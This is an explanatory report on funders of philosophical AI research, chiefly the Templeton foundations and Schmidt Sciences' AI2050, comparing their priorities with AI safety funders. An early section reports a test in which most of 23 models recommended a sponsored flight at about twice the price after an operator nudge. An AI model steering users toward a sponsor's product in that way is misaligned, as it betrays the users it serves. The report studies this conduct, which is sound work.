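# Who funds philosophical research on AI, and how their priorities compare with those of AI safety funders

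## What is normative AI research, and who pays for it?

Normative AI research studies how AI systems should behave and how people should use and govern them. Philosophers do much of this work, often alongside lawyers and computer scientists. The money comes from a small, varied set of funders: the Templeton foundations, Schmidt Sciences, universities, national research councils, AI companies, and philanthropists who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

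Much of the field concerns value alignment, usually described as the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions or values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that this description leaves open what or whose values should be the target. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into the technical question of how to encode values in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative question of which values, if any, people ought to encode.

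### Technical, normative and policy questions

A language-model agent is an AI system that uses a language model and tools to take actions for a user. Suppose a user asks such an agent to compare flights to Lisbon and buy one, and the company behind the agent takes money from airlines that want to appear first. Commercial arrangements roughly like this already exist. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that by May 2026 ChatGPT could show advertisements below its answers to people on the free and cheaper plans.

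A technical researcher would ask how to make the agent pick the flight that best fits the request, even when its operator's instructions favour a sponsor. Experiments can answer much of this question. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a soft nudge from the operator. The paper reports a follow-up that tested four instructions users could add themselves. The most effective instruction cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, on average, across ten open-source models, and to zero across two from OpenAI.

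These numbers don't settle whether the agent does wrong by favouring a sponsor even when the flight is good, the label is clear and the user is happy. That is a normative question, so more test runs would not settle it either. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, and that a conflict of interest breaches this duty whether or not anybody is harmed. On this view, correcting the agent's answers would not be enough, because the developer would keep both the rival interest and control over the features that affect the user. The paper's argument is about a developer's interest in keeping users engaged, but it applies easily to commissions from airlines. Someone who judges actions only by their results would see nothing wrong where the user loses nothing.

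A policy researcher would ask what a government should do about such agents. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect that by default the first successful agents will serve the platform companies that control them. They want agents that serve only the user, and propose public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, open technical standards, and market regulation. Whether those measures would work, what they would cost and who would enforce them are policy questions. Policy and normative research overlap, since the case for regulating rests on a normative view of what platforms owe their users.

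The normative questions remain even without the airlines. An agent that follows the instruction "book the cheapest flight" to the letter may book two connections and a night on an airport floor, while one that follows the user's intention will not. One that serves the user's interests might advise against a trip the user cannot afford, and one that follows wider social values might suggest taking the train. Gabriel separates these targets, along with several kinds of preference, and argues that they differ more than the common use of "alignment" suggests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among the agent, the user, the developer and society, in which an agent can go wrong by favouring one of them at another's expense.

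Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers could solve the technical part now and leave the choice of values for later. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Utilitarianism has the same structure, since it holds that people should bring about the greatest total happiness. Rights fit less well, because a right forbids some acts however large the total. The choice of training method may therefore make some moralities easier to build in than others. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) mentions a more practical constraint, that data for one target may be more expensive or less reliable than data for another.

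Gabriel raised the point about reinforcement learning only as a possibility, and before developers began to train language models on written principles, which can at least mention rights. Still, if something like it holds, a funder who pays only for engineering also has some unintended influence on the normative question. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that research leaned towards the technical side and warned that this risks neglecting important parts of the problem.

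### Why philosophers need outside money

A university post gives a philosopher who works alone the time and library they need, but work with computer scientists costs more. One example is the MINT Lab (Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory), which the philosopher Seth Lazar founded at the Australian National University and later moved to Johns Hopkins University. It studies what it calls normative competence, the ability to recognise and act on the reasons that apply to one's actions. According to MINT Lab's *Lab overview*, its tests mostly assess whether a model notices what matters in a case, connects its reasons to the facts, gets from reasons to a verdict, and judges consistently across cases, rather than scoring its moral verdicts, on which reasonable people disagree. Writing those cases, running them through a range of models and analysing thousands of words of output requires engineers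 and computing power, which philosophy departments do not normally budget for.

It also means junior researchers. From July 2021 to June 2024, the lab ran a project on whether people lose moral skill when machines take over moral decisions. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* lists the grant as $233,680. MINT Lab's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence (External Grant)* lists one postdoctoral researcher and reports that the university also contributed. By comparison, Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit, works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists a minimum salary of $236,000 a year, which is more than the foundation's entire three-year grant. Few universities could match that salary from their own budgets.

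Smaller sums go on computing and travel. The Cosmos Institute's *Fast Grants*, typically under $5,000 each, include help with AI tools for scholars in philosophy and the humanities. Workshops matter because people in a young field share few journals or departments and need other ways to find each other. Funders use the term "field-building" for spending on workshops, fellowships, prizes and training that aims to create a research community rather than any one result. Schmidt Sciences gave Lazar's lab $50,000 for field-building, according to MINT Lab's *Schmidt Sciences AI 2050 Normative Philosophy of Computing Grant*.

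### The funders

A single lab can draw on nearly all of these funders at once. MINT Lab's profile of its director, Seth Lazar, lists projects funded by the Australian Research Council, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google, OpenAI and an insurance company.

The Templeton foundations spend the investor John Templeton's fortune on what they call big questions, and AI is one of many subjects they fund. In 2025, for example, the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave US$797,000 to a hub that studies minds "from bees to artificial intelligence", in the words of Macquarie University's *Minds meet machines in new $1.2m Macquarie research hub* (2025). Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It says its AI2050 programme asks researchers to imagine that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work on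 what would bring that about.

Universities pay researchers' base salaries. Some also run their own funding schemes or add to outside grants. The Australian National University, for example, helped pay for a study of AI in insurance alongside a research council and an insurer. National research councils award public money by competition, usually across all disciplines, so a philosopher of AI competes with chemists and historians.

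A safety funder is a philanthropic funder whose main reason for paying for AI work is to reduce catastrophic or existential risk. The largest grants come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A recruitment notice from Open Philanthropy divides its AI work into governance and policy, technical safety, and "capacity building", which is close to field-building. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the need for computing. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) reported. Philosophy is a small part of what Resolution does, so the figure doesn't measure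 what safety funders spend on normative work, but it does give an idea of how much they could spend.

AI companies give some grants, and they also employ philosophers directly. Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026), in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that a growing number of AI labs were doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that it had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, complained of the lack of actual figures and dismissed talk of a "haemorrhaging" of philosophy departments, because there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs. The companies' motives are also disputed, and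 The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* relays the suspicion that they hire philosophers partly for show, a practice called "ethics-washing".

### Forms of money, and how much freedom each leaves

The most common form is the project grant, which pays for a particular piece of work over a fixed period. Applicants often write their plan in response to a request for proposals, a public call that states the questions the funder will fund and the rules for applying. For example, Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Lazar's team $999,986 for *Language Model Agents and Society*, a three-year project starting in November 2024. The plan has three phases, in which the team first assesses the effects of such agents on society, then works out norms for them, and then turns the norms into proposals for design and regulation. The listed questions are broad (one is which values should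 guide the design of agents), so the team has some freedom within the plan, but it would have to go back to the funder if it lost interest in agents halfway through.

Fellowships back a person, but they differ from project grants only in degree, since the Australian Research Council's fellowships also support a four-year project. Weinberg (2026), in *Philosophers Among Recent ARC Future Fellowship Winners*, puts these awards at roughly AU$1 million each. AI2050 fellowships last two years, and one cohort of 25 fellows shared up to $12 million, or at most $480,000 each on average. In the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*, a 2025 fellow said the award gave him "the freedom – and the responsibility" to turn ideas into tools. Recipients tend to praise funders when awards are announced, but the longer horizon is an advantage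 for anyone whose ideas may change.

An unrestricted grant funds a lab or a person rather than a specific project. It formally gives researchers the most freedom of any type of grant, but those who hope for a second one still have reason to consider the donor's priorities.

A donor-advised fund is defined by where the money is held, so its grants may come with tight restrictions or few. A donor pays money into an account at a charity, usually takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the charity where to send it. Lazar's MINT Lab received US$480,000 from one such fund, the Survival and Flourishing DAF, and describes the money as a gift in support of its research on sociotechnical AI safety. This field studies risks from AI by combining technical methods with the study of the institutions and people around the system. Because the gift supports a field rather than a single project,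 it gives the lab more freedom than the Templeton plan but less than an unrestricted grant would.

Prizes mostly reward finished work, so the researcher has already chosen the topic when the money arrives. OSPAIC's *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* announces $10,000 from the Cosmos Institute for the best paper at a conference in June 2027. A prize of that size cannot pay a postdoctoral researcher, but it can draw attention to a subject. The titles in the Berggruen Institute's *2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition Winners* show that all three winning essays dealt with consciousness. The English-language winner received $50,000.

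Employment is another way to fund this research, although it is not a grant. An employer can reassign researchers, while a foundation cannot. But Resolution tells applicants that it is still developing its philosophy agenda and that early recruits will help set it, which gives them more say than many project grants allow.

### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

Safety funders worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. They fear that developers may build AI systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to align them, and that people could not then correct or stop these systems. Resolution thinks superintelligence might arrive "in the next few years".

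Many of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Effective altruists usually compare causes by their expected benefit, which is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a $1 million grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the grant would save 8,000 lives in expectation at $125 each, far less than the best global health charities spend to save a life. Critics of this reasoning point out that nobody can measure the one-in-a-million probability it depends on.

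Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists regard extinction as far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everybody but lets humanity recover, because extinction would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. A funder does not have to accept this view to worry about AI, since the risk to the eight billion people alive today is reason enough.

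Safety funders also fund philosophy. Resolution's advertisement for philosophers, which also appeared on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, lists questions about what honesty and deference mean for a model, what moral competence would consist in, and which moral theories should guide a model's behaviour. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's project on agents covers a similar question, which values should guide their design. Given this overlap, it is unclear whether safety funders and the other funders of philosophy have different priorities, and whether any difference changes what philosophers study. It might not, if each funder finds people who were already working on its favourite questions.

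## What do the Templeton foundations pay for?

The Templeton foundations are three legally separate organizations: the John Templeton Foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust. Even Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, credited the wrong one in its post *Templeton Grant for Philosophy of Creative Intelligence* and had to correct it. Applicants have to tell them apart, because the foundations choose their topics separately and take applications in different ways.

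### One founder, three foundations

John Templeton thought that nobody had yet understood even 1% of what there is to learn about "spiritual realities", and he wanted people to use scientific methods to learn the rest, according to Daily Nous' *Future of Templeton Philosophy Funding Uncertain*. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Requests Bold Research Ideas* (2025), its vice-president Nick Higgs says Templeton thought that no religion had sole claim to the truth, and that scientists should be just as humble about what they take reality to be.

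Of the Templeton foundations, the John Templeton Foundation matters most to philosophers in the United States. Its 2023 tax return (Form 990-PF) shows $126.8 million in grants that year and net assets with a book value of $2.94 billion at the start of the year. The foundation divides its money among six areas, ranging from physics to free markets. Coefficient Giving's commitment to Resolution alone could exceed the foundation's total grants for 2023.

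According to UC Santa Cruz (2026), anyone may apply to the John Templeton Foundation, but it supports no project for more than five years and limits overheads, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, to 15% of direct costs. Applicants start with an online inquiry. The foundation's *Grant Calendar* lists deadlines of July 15, 2026 for inquiries and December 4 for most full proposals, and gives July 9, 2027 as the latest date for an answer, so applicants can wait almost a year for a decision. The foundation will issue its next guidance in 2027. Second grants are harder to get because a renewal generally requires a detailed plan for raising more than half of the cost elsewhere, according to University of St Andrews' *John Templeton Foundation*.

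The Templeton World Charity Foundation funds work on a list of subjects in its charter. According to its *Core Funding Areas*, "big questions" in science and religion take more than 60% of its resources. The other areas are character, free markets, genetics, voluntary family planning and the study of geniuses. Templeton named nineteen virtues that he thought crucial to a purposeful life, including thrift, humility and "future-mindedness". The foundation funds research on bad character only if the project has the wider purpose of promoting good character.

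Templeton World Charity Foundation often takes applications through themed calls. In its *Global Request for Planning Grants*, for example, it invited proposals, due by March 2026, for measuring polarisation within and between societies. The foundation is also choosing its next priorities. Between November 2025 and February 2026 it collected pitches of a few hundred words from researchers anywhere, and it expected to turn them into three or four programmes, each worth $5 million to $20 million over five to seven years.

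The Templeton Religion Trust has the narrowest focus of the three foundations, the understanding of religion and spirituality. It made none of the AI grants described below.

### The Diverse Intelligences calls

The World Charity Foundation has funded work on AI mainly through Diverse Intelligences, a programme it began in 2016 to study minds in people, animals and machines. Two of its funding calls show what it hoped to get from philosophers.

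The first, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Beyond the Turing Test*, is named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The foundation thought this test had kept researchers too focused on what machines can do and how closely they resemble people. It asked for a framework that would also cover how machines differ from people, and would connect intelligence to consciousness, emotion and ethics. One of its questions was whether damaging a machine or turning it off could ever wrong the machine. The foundation justified the call by citing Templeton's wish to explore human nature, discover fundamental structures and invest early.

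The foundation turned away projects mainly about new computing technology, projects with obvious commercial value and most work that another large funder would cover. It also ruled out projects that assume the human mind consists of an immaterial substance, reasoning that nobody can study how minds arise from physical processes after deciding in advance that they don't. This condition is surprising for a foundation devoted to spiritual progress, since many religious believers think of the soul in this way.

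The founder's own vocabulary is much more prominent in the second call, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Morality in the Machine Age*. The foundation asked for AI tools that would "propel human spiritual betterment", research in support of "human moral strengthening", and work connecting faith traditions with AI researchers. It feared that people who hand their decisions to machines will get out of practice at making them, and it preferred designs that repeatedly ask the user questions.

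A court might use software to predict which offenders will commit another crime. Under this call, a program that showed the judge where she had treated similar defendants differently and left the decision to her would have suited the foundation well, but it would have had little interest in one that sentenced people more fairly than she did.

Some of the call reads like a description of value alignment. The foundation wanted to know how people can ensure that the values they program into machines match their own, and it offered money for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. But it would not pay for fully autonomous machines, technology meant to replace human moral judgement, or general-purpose "AI morality monitors" that operate independently of any particular human choice. A safety funder could easily want such a monitor, because a system that catches another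 AI doing something dangerous is useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's character. The first call had welcomed work on the moral status of machines, but this one excluded it except within a broader study of agency.

The foundation also took the unusual approach of looking for laboratories and companies that already had technical funding and would take extra money for the moral side of the work. It expected most grants under the call to follow this pattern. It reasoned that companies were already paying for AI research that might make a profit, while hardly anyone paid to find out what AI does to people's moral capacities. This approach can make a small foundation's money go further, since it might pay for one philosopher on a project whose engineers and computers are already funded, but it also means that someone else has decided what to build.

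### Small grants and research hubs

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, ran a fellowship scheme that came close to this model. It received more than $225,000 from the World Charity Foundation to place junior philosophers, anthropologists and artists in AI laboratories, where they worked beside the engineers every day. The first fellow under the grant, the philosopher Jacob Browning, joined the New York University lab of Yann LeCun, who was then also chief scientist at Facebook AI Research. Browning's task was to notice philosophical questions the engineers might overlook and to offer cautionary observations.

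Many of the foundation's AI grants were about this size. For 2020, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Explore the projects we’ve funded* lists grants to the University of North Carolina on whether AI can strengthen human virtues, the University of Washington on how AI might learn moral intelligence from people in different cultures, a Buddhist institute on selves, ethics and AI, and the Center of Theological Inquiry on the pastoral uses of machine intelligence. Each was between $233,000 and $234,000, which suggests that applicants had learned to aim for a ceiling. Seth Lazar's first grant, on moral skill, was also just under this apparent ceiling. Another page of the foundation's database shows that Duke University had received $205,147 two years earlier to study how AI could enhance human moral intelligence.

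The grant that Daily Nous misattributed gave $260,000 to Joshua Shepherd, a philosopher at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, to study creative intelligence. His team set out to learn how possible actions come to mind, partly by studying cases of improvisation, and how feelings such as curiosity, boredom and confidence steer creative work. AI first comes up at the end of the plan, where the team asks about the benefits and drawbacks of using it to support human creativity.

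In 2025 the foundation put larger sums into three research hubs, totaling nearly $2.8 million (Templeton World Charity Foundation, *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs*, 2025). The Macquarie hub, which Andrew Barron directs, studies among other things how institutions should combine human and artificial intelligence to make decisions. Macquarie University says its grant will mainly pay for short fellowships and workshops for early-career researchers.

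Princeton's hub has $799,999 over two years, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Natural and Artificial Minds*. Its leaders, Tom Griffiths, Tania Lombrozo and Sarah-Jane Leslie, want to know why people can learn so much from so little compared with AI systems, and what kinds of understanding there are, such as causal, linguistic and aesthetic. The largest award went to a centre led by Josep Call and Amanda Seed. It was worth $1.19 million, according to University of St Andrews' *Funding success for the Global Centre for Diverse Intelligences* (2025). The centre's themes include plants, swarms, creativity and what the builders of artificial general intelligence can learn from biological learning. It will distribute half of its initial funding as seed grants.

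The hubs have some freedom to choose projects within the programme. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Research Hub Application Guidance Document* required applicants to agree that all research during the award would fit the mission of Diverse Intelligences. Most of the hubs' questions are about how minds work, and few are about how AI systems ought to behave, so their work is at best borderline normative AI research.

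### Consciousness

The Templeton World Charity Foundation has spent far more on consciousness than on AI and virtue. In *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, it argued that scholars could draw different conclusions from the same data, which had left each theory isolated from the others. It created its consciousness programme to address this problem through adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on experiments for which their theories predict different results.

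The largest of these grants, $6,028,087 in 2019, went to the Max Planck Society to test two well-known theories of consciousness against each other. The global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, while integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly the parts of a physical system act on one another. In 2020, New York University received $3,230,000 for a similar contest between first-order and higher-order theories. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as being in that state, and first-order theories deny this. In 2021, DataCite received $1,261,137 to try out better ways of sharing data in consciousness studies, so that results would be easier to check. All three figures come from the Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant records.

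These experiments on brains also bear on machines. If consciousness depends on broadcasting, a computer program with the right organisation might be conscious. Defenders of integrated information theory usually deny that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious, whatever program it runs. The results therefore matter to anyone who wants to know whether switching off an AI system could wrong it. Donors concerned with AI safety have begun to fund work on related questions. Good Ventures, for example, gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a group whose subjects include the interests of artificial beings (Weinberg 2026, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*).

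### The John Templeton Foundation turns to AI

Diverse Intelligences is ending. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences Strategic Evaluation* describes the hubs and a fellowship programme as the final activities of its current phase, and the foundation is paying consultants $259,660 to assess them by mid-2028. The foundation did not mention AI when it announced its search for new priorities. AI could still be chosen, since the search was open to any theme within the foundation's mission, but the larger commitment has moved to the John Templeton Foundation.

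That commitment is the Intelligence Venture, the first programme to run across all six of the John Templeton Foundation's areas. In *Intelligence*, the foundation promises more than $60 million in grants over three years, starting in 2026. Spread evenly, each year's share would be about a sixth of what the foundation gave away in 2023. AI will get only part of the money, because the venture also covers cells, bee colonies, forests and the question of whether intelligence belongs to "the fabric of reality itself".

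Philosophers can apply to the John Templeton Foundation through its Religion, Science, and Society area. For 2026, the foundation invited proposals there on how philosophical and theological traditions have understood intelligence, and on what they can contribute to research on artificial and collective minds. Applicants had to say which conception of intelligence they meant, "whether human, divine, or arising from other domains". The foundation offered less than $260,000 for small studies and up to $2.5 million for large collaborations, and it favoured interdisciplinary teams. It currently wants the public outreach it funds, including films, podcasts and events, to be about intelligence too.

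The John Templeton Foundation also awarded $4.2 million to the three-year project described in the University of Rochester's *Can AI want something?* The physicist Gourab Ghoshal leads a team of physicists, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists from several institutions. They want to find out why a bacterium swims towards food on its own behalf while a machine pursues goals that people have given it, and whether an artificial system could ever act on its own behalf. The team is studying the philosophy of agency and meaning, building mathematical models of systems that arise and sustain themselves, and developing a theory of "semantic information", the information that living things gather and organise to survive. Ghoshal's stated aims are to understand ourselves better and to give the builders of intelligent systems a firmer scientific basis, whereas a safety researcher might study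 the same question for fear of an AI with goals of its own.

Two other grants are closer to the founder's religious and moral interests. The University of Oxford has £1.6 million for "God and the Machine", a three-year project under Lyndon Drake that begins in December 2026. Its researchers will run experiments on how language models handle theological texts and study how AI systems already shape what people desire, believe and support politically. At Notre Dame, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's ethics institute received $2.04 million to help more than 50 academics design courses on living well with powerful AI. Heinzekehr writes in *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good* that all the courses will be rooted in virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character.

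### How often catastrophe comes first

Most of the two foundations' AI grants start from questions about what minds are or how people can live well. This is true of projects as different as a physicist's question about bacteria and a course on virtue. Most of the grants support work on how AI affects a human capacity, such as moral judgement, creativity or faith, or on what comparison with AI reveals about that capacity. They seldom concern disaster. The description of the Intelligence Venture mentions extinction once, as something some people expect from superintelligence, before turning to the question of who should be steering.

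The Templeton World Charity Foundation's database contains two large exceptions. From 2015 to 2018, the foundation gave $2,744,668 to *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a project led by the philosopher Huw Price at Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The grant resembles a safety funder's. The project aimed to make human extinction from technology less likely, and its description lists AI and biotechnology as possible sources of catastrophe, with a warning that AI might take the power to cause one out of human hands altogether. A follow-up led by the astronomer Martin Rees, *A Science of Global Risk*, received $1,606,435 for 2019 to 2022. It covered pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI.

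These exceptions are only two grants in a database of more than 600, but Price's alone was nearly three times as large as the four 2020 grants on virtue, culture, Buddhism and pastoral care combined. The foundation filed both under "Other Charitable Purposes", outside the subjects in its charter, which suggests that its staff did not see catastrophe as part of their normal work. AI is not central to that work either. The two Cambridge grants total $4.35 million, and in 2020 the foundation gave slightly more than that for the genetic rescue of the American chestnut tree. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's lists of grants for 2026 include studies of charter schools in Bogotá and flat taxes in Bulgaria.

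The database is an imperfect test, because you can't always tell from a grant's title what the team does. "Autonomy and Moral Attribution", a 2020 Princeton grant, could be about machines or people. The titles of two Templeton World Charity Foundation projects, "AI and Human Flourishing" (a 2023 pilot at Oxford) and "Language Model Agents and Society" (Lazar's second project), at least fit the usual pattern.

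### The dispute over taking the money

Philosophers have argued for years about whether to accept Templeton grants. The best-known critic was Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind and prominent atheist, who made his case in a letter to Daily Nous in July 2023. Dennett wrote that the John Templeton Foundation helped pay for Cambridge's celebration of Darwin's bicentenary in 2009 and made the organisers schedule workshops on Darwin and religion, including a talk on how God had arranged for evolution to produce a species worthy of him. He said the foundation had also required the organisers of other workshops to include theologians, and he stopped taking its money.

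Dennett's deeper complaint was that the foundation funded respectable science to lend prestige to the research on spirituality it also funded. He compared it to an heiress who fills a museum with masterpieces so that her boyfriend's paintings will look better among them. He said that in about 2014 he had asked a representative why the foundation did not split in two, and that the representative came close to admitting the strategy. He did not accuse grantees of bending their results. He had strongly praised a book by Alfred Mele, a philosopher with Templeton funding, and denied ever suggesting that Mele had given in to pressure. By 2023 he also thought the foundation had changed its policies in response to its critics.

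Dennett's account is first-hand, but he was hostile to the foundation and offered no documents for events up to fourteen years earlier. The foundation's statement to Daily Nous did not answer him, since it came the day before his letter and dealt with another matter. Others replied to him in the comments. One, who knew the scientific study of religion well, wrote that most people in that field are atheists, that Templeton charities fund much of their work, and that the funders do not interfere with a project once they have made the grant. A former senior vice-president of the foundation wrote that it had consistently opposed intelligent design. Both are in a position to know, but both also have reasons to defend the foundation. Their comments are evidence against the idea that it suppresses unwelcome findings, but much weaker evidence against Dennett's complaint, which was about conditions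 the foundation set before it paid.

Another commenter thought that nobody should accept money from a funder with an agenda about what is true, because the agenda influences the researcher's motives and taints the work. If that is right, it applies to safety funders and AI companies as much as to Templeton. A different commenter saw nothing wrong with a foundation funding research that fits its outlook, arguing that biases of all kinds influence research anyway and that the remedy is to have many funders with different agendas.

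The AI grants offer some evidence for each side. Oxford's project is openly theological, and the call on morality explicitly asked for spiritual betterment. Yet the descriptions of Shepherd's project and of the three hubs don't mention religion. Even in physics and biology, where the World Charity Foundation requires applicants to explain the theological or philosophical impact of their work, an atheist philosopher can apply in good conscience by explaining only the philosophical impact.

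In July 2023, the foundation sent a statement about its decision to close its Philosophy and Theology department, which it merged with two others to form Religion, Science, and Society. The website Daily Nous called the foundation the largest single funder of philosophical projects in the United States. The site roughly estimated that philosophers had received $57 million from the foundation in the five years up to 2016, compared with $7 million from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The foundation's spokesman, Benjamin Carson, said that philosophical questions remained a priority, that the foundation had never set aside a fixed sum for any discipline, and that it still employed people with experience of philosophy grants. An anonymous commenter with long experience of the foundation didn't believe him, and predicted that it would turn philosophers down because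 nobody on its staff could tell good proposals from bad ones.

That prediction was too pessimistic. Since then, the foundation has paid for the philosophical strand of the Rochester project and for Sullivan's courses. In September 2026 it also backed a project on meaning that brings philosophers and theologians together with psychologists and natural scientists (Morningstar, 2026, *CPS Receives John Templeton Foundation Grant to Explore Meaning*). But in each case philosophy shares the grant with other disciplines, as some commenters expected when they warned that "interdisciplinary" would mean less philosophy. Only a new count like the one for the years before 2016 could show whether philosophers now get less in total. The change in topics is clearer. In 2026 Religion, Science, and Society considered only proposals on intelligence, on how people find meaning and on imagined futures. A metaphysician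 who works on the nature of time would have struggled to fit any of these topics, while a philosopher of AI could have applied under the first.

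## How does Schmidt Sciences support philosophers of AI?

Schmidt Sciences supports philosophers mostly through AI2050, a fellowship programme that covers nearly every kind of AI research. It also pays for two philosophy prizes, but it has no programme just for philosophers. Two other programmes, one for the humanities and one for technical research on AI safety, are open to some work by philosophers.

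### How AI2050 chooses its fellows

Eric Schmidt and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google since 2022, devised AI2050 and co-chair it. Eric and Wendy Schmidt have committed $125 million to it over five years, according to Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Futures, an earlier philanthropic venture of the couple's, named the first fellows in 2022.

*MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) reports that all fellows must imagine a 2050 in which AI has been hugely beneficial and answer the question "What happened?" The question encourages people to look for things to build or fix. It leaves open what "beneficial" means and who decides, even though a world in which machines did nearly all the work might look wonderful to one person and pointless to another.

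According to AI2050's *Fellows Community*, all fellows come from closed nominations, so philosophers cannot apply. The John Templeton Foundation, by contrast, accepts online inquiries. AI2050 generally reserves five awards a year for senior fellows, who are established researchers, and fifteen for early-career fellows, who are postdoctoral researchers or do not yet have tenure. It makes more awards when the nominees are very strong, and since 2023 it has named at least 19 early-career fellows every year. AI2050 looks for ambitious, interdisciplinary work that is hard to fund elsewhere, which describes much of the philosophy of AI. But closed nominations favour people the nominators already know, which puts philosophers with few contacts in computer science at a disadvantage.

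The awards have grown. Schmidt Futures offered the first early-career fellows up to $300,000 each over two years and set aside up to $7 million for the seven senior fellows of 2023. The 28 fellows of 2025 share $18 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship ensure AI benefits society*. That averages about $640,000 each, compared with at most $480,000 in 2024, but it covers three years instead of two, so the yearly amount may be slightly lower.

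### Normative questions among the ten hard problems

Fellows work on a list of ten "hard problems", the tenth of which is what it means to be human. Manyika based the list, *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, on conversations with many experts and last updated it in June 2023. All but one of the entries begin with "Solved", as if written in 2050. Manyika explains that "solved" can also mean making enough progress to stay well ahead of a problem as AI advances.

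The first three problems are overcoming the scientific limits of current systems, making them reliable and secure, and controlling and aligning very powerful AI. The next three concern AI's benefits, such as progress on disease and climate change, an economy that works for people who do not build AI, and wider access to the technology. Problem 7 is about using AI responsibly in different settings and cultures, and problem 8 is about misuse and competition between countries. The last two are about how institutions and people's idea of themselves should change alongside AI.

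The word "normativity" appears once, at the end of a long list of examples under problem 3, and Manyika does not explain it. Philosophers use the term for anything to do with what people ought to do or believe, so it could cover most of ethics. The other examples include systems that rewrite themselves, goals that drift and catastrophic risks, and a safety funder could adopt nearly the whole entry.

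Problem 7 requires developers to take account of different cultures and of everyone with a stake in how an AI system works, which raises the question of whose values should count. Problem 9 covers how governments and civic institutions adapt, which political philosophers would connect with what makes an authority legitimate. In problem 10, Manyika borrows from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted that people freed from economic need would face the "permanent problem" of how to live well. Its examples are humanistic ethics, human exceptionalism, a world without economic striving, and meaning and purpose, much of which would suit the Templeton foundations.

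Some entries that look technical also raise normative questions. Problem 2, for example, includes bias and fairness. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and one group of applicants repays less often than another. The bank can make the model approve both groups at the same rate or make it equally accurate for both, but it usually can't do both. Statisticians can prove that the two goals conflict, but which one is fair is a normative question. The list has no entry for the moral status of machines, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation had raised in its call on the Turing test, though "human exceptionalism" comes close.

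### How many fellows are philosophers?

Fellows count as philosophers in the table if they have a university post in philosophy, including the history and philosophy of science, or a doctorate in philosophy.

| Cohort | Fellows | Philosophers | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 4 | John Tasioulas (senior), Sina Fazelpour, Karina Vold, John Zerilli |
| 2023 | 26 | 2 | Linda Eggert, Atoosa Kasirzadeh |
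| 2024 | 25 | 1 | Raphaël Millière |
| 2025 | 28 | 0 | – |
| 2026 | 28 | 1 | David Danks (senior) |

This makes seven philosophers among the first 99 fellows and eight among all 127. For 2026, Weinberg (2026), in *Philosopher Among New AI2050 Senior Fellows*, counted one philosopher among the six senior fellows and none among the 22 early-career ones. The totals are minimums because AI2050's list gives each fellow's rank and university but not the department, so it is easy to miss someone with a philosophy doctorate who moved into another field.

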